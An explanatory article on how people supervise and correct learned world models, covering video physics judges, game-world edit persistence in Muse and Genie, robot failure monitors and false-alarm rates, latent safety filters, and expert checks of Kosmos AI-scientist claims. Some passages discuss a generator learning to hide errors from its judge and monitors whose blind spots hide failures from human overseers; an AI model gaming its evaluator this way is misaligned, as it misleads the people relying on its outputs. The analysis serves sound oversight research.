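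The experiment shows that a learned simulator can follow a correct description even when it contradicts the training data, but not that a supervisor would notice what needed describing. The manual was always accurate and covered every character, while a real supervisor would have to spot the wrong assumption in a plan and would sometimes be mistaken about the environment. The game also gave the model each character's identity and position separately, so it did not have to find them in an image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that grid worlds "severely underrepresent the real world".

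### Rating whether a prediction is physically possible

Since 2025, several groups have asked people to rate how realistic the simulator's predictions are. The raters look for errors such as objects that float, pass through each other or move before anything touches them. This comes closer to addressing the weakness in ReQueST, because the ratings can show that the simulator is wrong.

In *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,336 complete ratings of videos from 14 generators. Each rating answered eight questions. Five concerned physics, such as whether liquids flow naturally, and the other three covered picture quality and whether the video followed its instructions. When the researchers converted the ratings of 65 voters into comparisons between pairs of videos, voters agreed on the better one 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, each voter would have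 been right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.70. But the errors may not be independent, and a violation that everybody misses doesn't lower agreement.

The researchers then trained a small AI judge on the labels, which predicted violations with 8.6% higher average accuracy than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also used the judge to train a video generator, by maximising

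E[Σ R(x, c, g)]

where x is a generated video, c is its prompt, g is one of the rating questions, and R is the judge's score on that question. The judge answers yes or no, and the score is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. Since this difference changes smoothly, the training procedure can calculate how to adjust the generator's weights to raise it. Li and colleagues report that this noticeably improved the generator as a world model.

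A generator trained this way is rewarded for satisfying the judge even where the judge is wrong, so it could learn to hide physical errors instead of avoiding them. One possible remedy, based on ReQueST's first criterion, is to show people the videos that the judge now scores highest and retrain the judge on their answers. Li and colleagues collected their labels before training the generator.

The choice of what to reward also matters. *WorldReasonBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, has 15 trained annotators score videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal, then combines the scores with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A video with 2 for reasoning and 5 for each of the other two gets 3.8 overall, the same as one with 5 for reasoning and 3 for each of the other two. Someone choosing a robot's world model would want the second video to score much higher.

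The most detailed ratings for robotics come from Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*. Four annotators with robotics experience judged about 2,000 generated videos of robots handling objects, answering yes or no on six physical criteria and on whether the robot followed its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drafted an explanation for each violation. The annotators rechecked any violation it couldn't explain and discarded items whose explanations were wrong. That left more than 12,000 ratings for training and testing a judge.

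The new judge agreed with people on 73.7% of 1,400 ratings kept back for testing, which were balanced between violations and correct behaviour. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed on 71.1%. The new judge's lead over earlier judges designed for video was larger. Given pairs of videos from generators absent from its training data, it picked the video that people preferred in 38 of 50 cases, while the earlier judges did so in 17 to 28.

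Chu and colleagues used the judge to score 13 video world models, and all 13 scored lowest on the same two criteria. One was whether contact caused movement properly, which a video fails if an object rises while the gripper is closed on empty air. The other was whether objects were supported and moved naturally. Kling 3.0, the best model overall, passed each about 85% of the time. These are serious weaknesses in a model meant to predict what a robot's grip will do. But the judge was also least accurate on these criteria, agreeing with people 69.5% and 65.8% of the time, so its scores are least certain on the criteria that matter most for robots. The researchers leave training world models with the judge to future work.

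A physically possible video can still be a wrong prediction. If a robot pushes a box, the box may slide or tip over, and a rater who doesn't know its weight may accept a video of either. *AxE* (2026) therefore shows annotators a reference video alongside two generated ones and asks which of the two is closer to the reference. Its automatic measure of fidelity ranked nine models in nearly the same order as the annotators, with a correlation of 0.90. A real recording is a much better standard than plausibility, but it exists only for actions that somebody has already taken. Recording a fall from a cliff would require the fall, which ReQueST was designed to avoid.

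## Editing generated game worlds

An invented world has no real recording to compare it with. If a game designer decides that a guard should stand by the gate, the guard belongs there. Game design is therefore a convenient place to test whether a learned simulator keeps a person's changes, without also having to ask whether those changes are true.

Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025) measured this in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, using the World and Human Action Model, which they built at Microsoft with the game studio Ninja Theory. Microsoft Research also calls the model Muse.

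### Frames and button presses in one sequence

The researchers trained Muse on a single game, *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight in 3D arenas. Ninja Theory supplied about 500,000 recorded sessions, totaling more than seven years of play. The researchers sampled the sessions ten times per second, each time taking a frame (the picture on the screen) and the state of the player's controller.

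The researchers turned the frames and controller inputs into tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed list. A separate network encodes each frame as 540 tokens, each with 16,384 possible values. The controller takes another 16 tokens, one for each of its 12 buttons and two for each of its two sticks, which move along two axes. A button is either pressed or not, and the researchers rounded the position on each stick axis to one of 11 values, so there are 12 × 2 + 4 × 11 = 68 possible controller tokens.

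One moment of play therefore takes 556 tokens. Muse is a transformer that takes in up to ten moments, or 5,560 tokens, and predicts the next token over and over. After 540 predictions it has a new frame, after 16 more it has the player's next move, and then it starts on the following frame. The frames are what make it a world model, since for those it estimates

p(next frame | last second of frames and controller moves)

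whereas its predictions of the controller imitate a human player. A user can overrule either kind. They can push the stick forward themselves and let the model draw the consequences, or paint a new object into a frame and let the model carry on from there.

### What game creators asked for

The design was based on interviews with 27 people from eight studios: four independent studios, one large "AAA" studio and three teams that work on making games accessible. Most participants were in the US and the UK, and the others were in Belgium, India and Cameroon. Three or four colleagues from one studio joined each 90-minute video call and tried a mock-up of an AI design tool. They could describe a change in words, draw on the picture or supply reference images. The mock-up's results were scripted, so participants did not see what a real model could do.

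The researchers had planned to ask which kinds of input and output people preferred, but participants found that hard to discuss because they had more urgent complaints about the AI tools they already knew. They wanted a range of ideas that fitted the game's physics, style and story, and one studio's vice president said that AI was still poor at following specific rules and mechanics. They also wanted to make small adjustments, since they often recognised the right result only when they saw it. One chief operating officer said, "we just know something's off and we tweak". Text prompts are poorly suited to this way of working, because someone fine-tuning the arc of a grappling hook, for example, wants to change the arc itself and have the change persist.

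The sample leans towards people who are open to the technology, because the researchers recruited through a Microsoft start-up programme and took only studios that used AI tools or planned to. The paper also reports no trial in which game creators worked with Muse. The measures reflect what creators asked for, but it is still unknown whether a model that scores well on them would help anybody make a game.

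### Scoring consistency and diversity

The researchers drew three measures from the interviews. Consistency means a generated scene obeys the game's rules and stays coherent from frame to frame. Diversity means the model produces a meaningful range of continuations. Persistency means the model keeps the user's changes.

To score consistency, they gave the model the first second of 1,024 ten-second recordings it had not trained on, along with the player's controller moves throughout, and let it generate the rest. They compared the generated videos with the real ones using Fréchet Video Distance, a score that falls as two sets of videos become more alike in appearance and movement. The score compares whole sets, so one character walking through one wall would barely affect it. To check the score, two people reviewed three generated sequences from each of three stages of training and marked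 whether the level kept its shape, whether the character followed the controller, and whether it interacted correctly with things like walls and stairs. Their marks generally improved as the distance fell, but three sequences per stage is a small sample.

The diversity score uses only the controller moves. It is the Wasserstein distance

W(p, q) = min over π of ∫ c(x, y) dπ(x, y)

where p is the distribution of human moves, q is the distribution of the model's moves, c(x, y) is how far apart two moves are, and π is a way of pairing the two sets. If the human moves were a heap of sand and the model's moves another heap, W would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other. Uniformly random moves scored 5.3. The trained models came close to the distance between two random samples of human moves.

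This is good evidence about the overall mix of moves, but a designer would care more about the choices available in a single scene. The score pools moves from all 1,024 scenes, so a model that always continued a given scene the same way could still score well if its continuations together resembled human play. The paper's examples are closer to what the creators wanted. From one starting point, the character circles in place in one continuation and heads straight for a launch pad in another.

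### Testing whether an edit survives

For persistency the researchers relied on human raters. Two members of the team edited game frames by hand, adding either a Powercell (an object from the game), another player's character, or a type of launch pad called a Vertical Jumppad. They placed each one somewhere new but plausible, in eight scenes for Powercells and characters and four for Jumppads. (The main text gives eight for all three, but the number of videos only works out with four.)

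Muse then continued each scene for ten frames, or one second, after receiving 1, 5 or 10 edited frames. Every version ended on the same edited frame, so the versions differed only in how many edited frames the model received. The team generated ten continuations for each case, 600 in all. They left the controller idle throughout to keep the camera still and the addition in view.

Seven other members of the team judged the videos without knowing how many edited frames were used to generate each one. An edit counted as persisting if it stayed recognisable for the whole second, or if an edited-in character left the frame in a believable way. Two raters judged each video in half of the sample and agreed on 90% of those videos. When they disagreed, the stricter judgement counted.

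| Edited frames supplied | Powercell | Character | Vertical Jumppad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 98% |

Supplying ten edited frames was not much better than supplying five. Edits failed more often in certain scenes, probably because the added object was small, blended into the background or was in an unusual place. One Powercell tended to vanish or turn into something else.

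An edit that persisted could also introduce behaviour that nobody had specified. One inserted enemy attacked the player and did damage. The raters judged only whether a character was still there, so the study counted such an edit as a success even if a designer would have wanted a harmless bystander.

The conditions were easy, with familiar objects in sensible places and hardly any movement. Making several edits at once would also lower the odds that all of them survive. If each of five edits independently has an 85% chance of surviving, all five survive only 44% of the time. But a failed edit is a small setback, since the designer can see the failure immediately and run the scene again. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 45%, at least one of three attempts should succeed about 83% of the time. That figure also assumes independence, which is optimistic because some scenes were much harder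 than others.

### Why a correction can fade

When a person corrects a planning model, the new rule applies to every later prediction. Editing one of Muse's frames changes only the situation from which the model predicts. The network's weights stay the same, including whatever they absorbed from years of play in which no Jumppad stood at that spot. Muse has to draw the Jumppad again in every new frame, and each time its training favours the original map. Persistency measures how often the human correction holds despite that training. This probably also explains why editing five frames works better than editing one, since an unexpected object is weak evidence about the scene in a single frame and much stronger evidence in five consecutive frames.

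The one-second clips don't test whether an edit lasts after it leaves the player's view. Muse takes in only ten frames at a time, so the last frame that a person edited drops out of its input after about ten new ones, just as the clip ends. After that, the Jumppad exists only in frames that the model generated. The model can copy it from one frame to the next while it stays in view. But if the player looks away for more than a second, the input no longer contains any trace of the Jumppad, and when the player looks back the model will most likely draw the bare ground of the original map. Kanervisto and colleagues did generate coherent sequences lasting two minutes, but those show that the model has learned the game's own maps, not that it can keep a designer's changes to them.

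### Text edits to a running world

Newer simulators take more of the past into account. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind model that generates a world from a text description and lets people move around it at 24 frames per second. While it runs, a user can type what the developers call a promptable world event, such as a change in the weather or a new character. The worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model's visual memory reaches back up to a minute, compared with one second for Muse. A character added by text should therefore still be there if the user looks away for half a minute, but perhaps not after two minutes.

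The first public version offered less control. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes a web app based on Genie 3 that opened to paying subscribers in the US in January 2026. The app lacked promptable events, so users couldn't use text to correct a world once they were inside it. They could preview and alter the opening image before entering, or build a new world from an existing prompt. Each world lasted at most 60 seconds.

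Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on October 27, 2026, accepts free-form text edits while the world is running. It went first to selected testers, with subscribers to follow. A scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google DeepMind warns on its *Genie 4* page that details and objects can drift, more noticeably as a simulation runs on and after several complex edits. This is a problem for people who revise a world through repeated edits, because a later correction may undo an earlier one.

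Genie 4 also places a language model between the person and the simulator. Google's Gemini adapts each request to the surrounding scene and steers events between requests, according to a Google post quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, a Czech report, adds that Gemini checks the generated frames to see whether each planned step succeeded, and revises the plan when the user intervenes. These checks could make edits last longer, since Gemini can check whether rain the user asked for is still falling. But adapting requests to the scene could also weaken edits, since a designer who asks for snow in a desert may want the mismatch. Google DeepMind's page gives no figures for how often edits persist, so Genie 4 can't be compared with Muse on this point.

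### Worlds stored as 3D files

Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs makes edits more durable by storing the edited world as a 3D file. Its tool *Marble* (2025) builds a scene from text, images, video or a rough layout of boxes and walls. A user can select part of a panoramic view and ask, for example, for all the kitchen counters to become black granite. Once the scene is exported, the counters stay granite until somebody changes the file. World Labs estimates in its documentation that editing the panorama takes about 20 seconds and creating a 3D world takes about five minutes. People who need exact positions can place the walls and objects themselves and use the text prompt only for the visual style.

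But very little happens in such a scene, because it contains a layout and no rules for what comes next. Although World Labs calls Marble a world model, its output is closer to a stage set. The company described interactivity as an opportunity for future models. A studio can load the scene into a game engine, where ordinary code controls what moves and falls. This seems a sensible division of labour for a game that has to ship, since programmers can read and correct the rules while the designer corrects the scenery.

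World Labs also makes models that generate a view frame by frame. In *RTFM* (2025), the company promises that a world "will never be forgotten" however long someone interacts with it, but this promise covers places that the user leaves and revisits, not edits. World Labs says it released its newest model, Atlas, on November 12, 2026. A demonstration in *Frameboy* (2026) streams Atlas at up to 15 frames per second while the user moves the camera. World Labs argues that people become cautious when they must wait minutes for a result, but are willing to try bad ideas when they see it immediately. People will therefore probably correct a world more often when they see the results sooner.

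### Where the creator's authority ends

The Jumppad lasted better than the other edits, even where the researchers had put it in a part of the map that has none in the real game. This is the right result for a designer trying out a new layout, but for someone who wants to know how the existing game plays at that spot, it is a false prediction, and dropping the Jumppad would have been better. The persistency score is the same in both cases because it measures how closely the model follows the person's edit, whether or not the person is right.

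The difference matters when people use generated worlds to learn about real places. In one example from World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model generates an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden is accurate, but everything around it is invented. A second photograph corrects the cottage next to the garden, but the house to the left stays imaginary until the model receives a third. Someone who lives there would notice the wrong house immediately, but anyone else would find it plausible and could edit it until they liked it without bringing it any closer to the real one. *No hay lenguaje ahí fuera*, a Spanish article about Atlas in Xataka, notes that three photographs of a room can't show what was behind the sofa.

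Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 does not reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, but it is also exploring the model's use for simulating robots. In one experiment, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene is rendering. SMARTmania describes a demonstration in which a humanoid robot plays draughts. A caption describing the robot picking up a piece in effect instructs Genie 4 to show that happening, so the video can illustrate the plan but is weak evidence that a real hand would grip the piece. The same caution applies when developers use generated streets as evidence about real vehicles.

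Another sample prompt for Genie 4 describes a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a lab plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. If a film director types that prompt, the model should show the sparks, but a chemist who wants to know whether the liquid would really spark needs to test the real liquid.

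## Robots that predict their own failures and ask for help

A robot can check its world model's predictions against what its cameras record a moment later. It can also use the model to predict a few steps ahead and call a person before something goes wrong. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. Most earlier robots that learned from human corrections needed constant human supervision.

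### From a predicted failure to a lesson

The robot first learns a policy, the program that chooses its actions, by imitating human demonstrations. Alongside it, the system trains a world model that makes its predictions in a compressed internal code. While the robot works, the system goes through these steps:

1. It runs the policy forward inside the world model to produce 200 rollouts of ten steps each.
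2. It measures how far the predicted states are from the most similar states in the demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, the situation is unfamiliar and the system calls a person.
3. If the situation is familiar, a failure classifier rates the predicted states. The system calls a person if five of the last ten checks point to failure, so one odd prediction is not enough.
4. The person watches, and takes over the controls if they think it necessary.
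5. After each round of work, the researchers retrain the policy, the world model and the classifier on all the recordings so far.

The classifier needs examples of failure, but collecting them could mean letting the robot break things. Liu and colleagues instead used the moments just before a person took over. The policy learns what to do from the person's corrections, and the classifier uses the timing of each takeover to learn when the person thought things were going wrong. The classifier therefore learns only what worries a person, which may not be what leads to failure. It also has nothing to learn from until somebody has intervened, so a person has to watch the whole first round.

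### Results over three rounds

The 2023 tests used one type of robot arm on two simulated and two real tasks. The table shows how often the robot and the person together completed each task. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method, calls for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated risk is high.

| Task | Round 2 | Round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100% | 88.1% |
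| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The researchers kept the number of interventions about equal between the methods, so the difference probably comes from calling for help at better moments and from what the policy learned as a result.

Even so, the robot's calls for help matched a person's judgement only loosely. In a separate test, a person watched entire runs and took over whenever they saw fit, and the researchers applied the detector to the same recordings. The number of steps that both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged, was between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the task. If both flagged the same number of steps, a score of 0.32 means about half of the detector's flags matched the person's. The older methods scored between 0.04 and 0.20. An early warning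 also reduces the overlap, so a low score isn't always bad.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended the approach to a single policy that performs many tasks. They trained one world model on 20 groups of simulated kitchen tasks and another on 50 real tabletop tasks, then kept both fixed while they continued to train the policy and the detectors. These models predict from past camera images alone, so they can show how a run usually continues from those images but can't be used to compare the results of two possible actions.

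The tests covered 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. Over three rounds, the first again under full supervision, the robot and person together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real tasks. This increase is better evidence that the robot learned from the interventions, because the combined success rate also reflects the person's help.

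The detector's accuracy varied widely between tasks. Its overlap with a person's interventions was 99.4% for placing a mug in a coffee machine but only 45.0% for turning off a tap.

Both papers measure the use of human effort with the score

success rate / (1 + H/T)

where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of time steps. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time alone scores 0.90, and so does one that succeeds 99% of the time with a person controlling a tenth of the steps. The score rose over the rounds in both studies, but that could reflect more success, less work or both. Liu and colleagues do report that the system called less often and people intervened less in the later rounds of the 2024 study. They don't say how many arms one person could look after at once, which is what a company with a fleet would want to know. The study had five operators, the 2023 study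 had one per task, and all the tasks were slow enough for a person to put mistakes right easily.

### How many calls are real

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector on a world model that takes the robot's planned actions into account. On simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, which is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone.

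Suppose both rates are 78% and the robot makes 1,000 runs. The share of calls that are real is

f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

where f is the robot's failure rate, d is the share of failures detected (0.78), and a is the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm (0.22).

| Failure rate | Real calls | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 234 | 154 | 66 | 60% |
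| 10% | 78 | 198 | 22 | 28% |
| 1% | 8 | 218 | 2 | 3% |

When the failure rate falls from 30% to 1%, the number of calls falls only from 388 to 226, and almost all of the remaining calls are false alarms. People who answer mostly false alarms may start to dismiss calls without looking properly, and long supervision can also dull their attention and skill. On shorter tabletop tasks, where *Foresight* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.94, the same calculation at a 10% failure rate gives 148 calls, 64% of them for real failures.

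Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. A detector that scores 0.78 could catch 58% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of successes. If 100 of 1,000 tasks fail, the robot would ask for help only 76 times, and 76% of those requests would be justified. But it would miss 42 failures, compared with 22 for a detector that is 78% accurate on both failures and successes. A coffee shop might accept the extra missed failures to avoid constant interruptions, but a hospital probably shouldn't.

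The real figures could be worse than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues report results for the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy, and they count an alarm as correct even if it comes too late for anyone to help. They also set the threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

The 2024 system from Liu and colleagues addresses the problem by calling less readily as the robot improves. It treats a state as unfamiliar if it is further from known states than θ% of ordinary recorded states are, with

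θ = 95.2 − 17.7e^(−3.2(1 − p))

where p is the share of the work done by people. (The printed formula has p in place of 1 − p, which would do the opposite of what the text describes, but the paper's graph uses 1 − p.) If people do everything, θ is 77.5, so 22.5% of ordinary states would count as unfamiliar. If the robot does everything, that falls to 5.5%.

### Failures that nobody sees

In the example with a 10% failure rate, the person answers 276 calls and finds nothing wrong in 198 of them. They could easily conclude that the system is too cautious, although it also missed 22 failures. Once the person stops watching everything, the world model and its detector determine what they see, so they miss the failures that the system misses.

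Retraining can make this worse. The classifier's examples of failure come from takeovers, and the papers describe labelling other robot-controlled steps as normal. If nobody noticed a failure, the classifier would therefore learn to treat the moments before it as normal. The adjustable threshold has a similar weakness. If people intervene less because they have stopped paying attention, p falls just as it would if the robot had improved, and the system asks them for help less often.

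Checking some of the runs that the system did not flag would be an easy safeguard. In the example, 22 of the 724 unflagged runs, or 3%, are failures. Someone who reviewed 100 of them at random would expect to find about three failures, enough to show that the detector misses some.

Another option is to keep the monitor fixed. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model that estimates the robot's progress on a task and calls a person when progress goes wrong. The paper reports tests on four simulated and four real tasks. A person's lapses can't gradually shift a fixed monitor, but it can't learn from their corrections either. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a prediction of future failure with a detector that recognises failure in the current image, so a problem the prediction misses may still set off an alarm once it becomes visible.

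*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) presents a robot whose world model learns from human interventions to predict when a person would step in, and whose policy learns to avoid those situations. On five real tasks, its success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, and people intervened less. But the policy learns to avoid what makes people step in, so this training wouldn't teach it to avoid dangers that people overlook.

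### Safety filters

Some failures happen too fast for a person to answer a call. A safety filter replaces a dangerous action automatically, and the Safeguarded AI programme in the UK plans a related kind of monitoring for formal models. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one on a learned world model. It gives each state z a safety value

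V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is already a failure, and z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. A negative V means that, according to the world model, the robot will fail whatever it does. For instance, once a robot has yanked an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down. If a proposed action would bring V too close to zero, the filter substitutes the safest action it can find.

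The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm with a bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. But the filter failed to prevent spills from bags of two kinds of M&M's, which were stiffer than the bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

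The filter also overrode a person controlling the arm who tried to pull the bag up sharply. That prevented a spill, but it reverses the usual arrangement, in which the person can override the robot. If the world model wrongly predicted a spill, the filter would stop the person from doing something harmless.

### Unfamiliar and confidently wrong

A world model may predict a safe future because it has never seen the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car heads into a hazard missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid.

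In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened more, replacing 38% of actions compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and it left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. It also reduced failures when a real arm replayed 50 sequences of moves that had toppled a Jenga tower.

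Like ReQueST's reward networks, these predictors can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery patch that makes it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors still agree with one another, UNISafe raises no alarm, and the car crashes.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes. When recent errors are larger, the filter allows for a wider range of possible states, and it evaluates each action by the worst state in that range. They tested four filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs did. In another test, where the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also did well. The new filter can react only after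 predictions have started to go wrong, so it offers little protection if the accident is the first thing the robot fails to predict.

Comparing predictions with observations doesn't help if the sensors can't show the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials, and a person watching the colour video would have had much the same difficulty. The filter never failed when it also had an infrared camera.

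In a second experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle full of rice. The world model had predicted a spill risk below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, because the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues also found that using the extra sensors in training could make a robot safer even if it later had only the colour camera, though it became more cautious.

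Sometimes the camera shows the danger, but the world model loses that information when it compresses the image. A filter that reads only the compressed code then can't tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, so it has to allow both or refuse both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this by grouping similar codes and actions. If 20 of 100 safe moves fall into groups that also contain a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 20 to block every recorded danger.

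They compared three designs in a simulated navigation task, all with the same limit on the probability of accepting a dangerous action. The best design left the world model unchanged and gave the filter its own network, trained to extract safety information directly from the camera image. It refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A separate network can recover information that the world model discards, but only if the camera recorded it. If safe wax and overheated wax look the same in the image, telling them apart requires another sensor, such as a thermometer.

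## Reviewing the findings of an AI scientist

A prediction about what a protein does to the human heart may take years of laboratory work to test, whereas a robot's cameras can test its predictions within moments. Until it is tested, somebody has to judge the protein prediction from the available evidence. Kosmos, an AI scientist that keeps its findings in a structured world model, makes dozens of such claims in a single run. Its developer, Edison Scientific, launched it in November 2025 at $200 a run.

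### How a run works

A scientist starts a Kosmos run by supplying a research objective and a dataset. In one run, the objective was to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury, and the data were chemical measurements from mouse brains. Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. Some are data analyses, in which an agent writes and runs code in a notebook, a document that holds the code and its results. The others are literature searches. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to its world model, which it queries to propose the next tasks.

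Once Kosmos rates the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a notebook or a paper. A run takes up to 12 hours and includes an average of 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches.

In the 2025 version of Kosmos, nobody could intervene between cycles. If the summary of an early analysis was wrong, later tasks could build on the error, and the scientist would see only the finished reports. People who noticed a mistake could add a warning to the instructions for another run. For example, the researchers noted in the data description for a run on solar cells that Kosmos had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's performance, and told it to prefer the values in a summary table.

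### A check of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists whether each was supported or refuted. For statements based on data, the experts analyzed the same dataset themselves. For statements about earlier research, they searched the literature. For synthesis statements, which interpret results, they judged whether the conclusion followed reasonably from the report. They were told not to use the reports' own links to code and papers.

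The published results are percentages, which fit the following counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The last column shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with each count. It uses the Wilson interval,

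(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of statements and z is 1.96. For 11 of 19, this gives 0.566 ± 0.203. On this evidence, Kosmos's interpretations could be right about a third of the time or about three quarters of the time.

They are probably less reliable than its data analyses, though. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of samples. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but the statements came from only three reports, and one mistake can make several statements in the same report wrong. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat greater.

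Parts of the procedure probably made Kosmos look better than it would to an ordinary reader. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was malformed or incomplete, the researchers clarified it or added information, then asked for a definite verdict. An ordinary reader has only the original statement. The experts also had to assume that the results behind each synthesis statement were correct. If 85.5% of those results are right, and errors in results and in reasoning are independent, only about half of the synthesis statements (0.855 × 0.579) are sound interpretations of a correct result.

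The check did not cover whether a statement was scientifically important. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable when they are not, and that it invents unusual measures that are hard to interpret.

The Kosmos evaluation also had no human baseline. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 paper on research by groups of agents, cites a 2018 study that tried to reproduce the results of 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and succeeded for only 26% of them. The 2026 paper does not compare this figure with the one for Kosmos, and the two measure different things, since many of the 2018 failures came from missing data or code. A fair comparison would have the same experts check statements from human-written papers, and some of those would fail too.

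### How much there is to review

Each report contains about 25 claims, so one run produces 75 to 100. At the overall error rate of 20.6%, 15 to 21 would be wrong, and nothing marks which ones. Reviewers should probably start with the synthesis statements, which made up 19% of the sample but 38% of the errors (8 of 21).

Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several findings. If a conclusion depends on three results from data analysis, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and one interpretation with a 57.9% chance, the chance that all four are right is 0.855³ × 0.579, or about 36%, if the errors are independent.

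Nobody has published how long a full review takes, but a rough estimate is possible. Each report draws on eight or nine agent tasks, so a run's reports depend on 24 to 36 tasks. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. If all the tasks were data analyses, an expert would need 48 to 72 hours to redo them from scratch.

Reviewers can judge claims faster if they don't redo the work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of scientific papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, judging 75 to 100 claims would take 12 to 16 hours.

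Even 72 hours is much less than the time Kosmos may save. Seven academic groups estimated that a run's findings would have taken them about six months on average. But in the launch announcement, Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks of Edison Scientific say the company often runs Kosmos several times on one objective, because each run can explore different avenues. Three runs would produce 225 to 300 claims, of which roughly 46 to 62 would be wrong. The reviewer also needs expertise in the field, so a lab can't easily give the job to whoever has time.

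### What a link to the code can settle

The links in a Kosmos report provide provenance, a record of where each claim came from, which should make some errors much quicker to find. One claim in the report on cooled mice was that a type of membrane fat correlated strongly with the molecule carnosine in the mice that stayed warm. The expert who checked this found only a weak correlation that was not significant, and concluded that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. The expert did not have access to the notebook and had to do a new analysis to discover this. Someone with the notebook could go straight to the lines that match values to mice.

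Another claim in the same report concerned the fat's share of a group of membrane lipids, which was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could help preserve membranes in the cold. The expert rejected this interpretation, partly because the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. The difference might also be too small to affect a membrane. A reader who followed a link to the code could confirm that the percentages were calculated correctly, but would still need to know biology to judge whether one percentage point matters to a mouse's brain.

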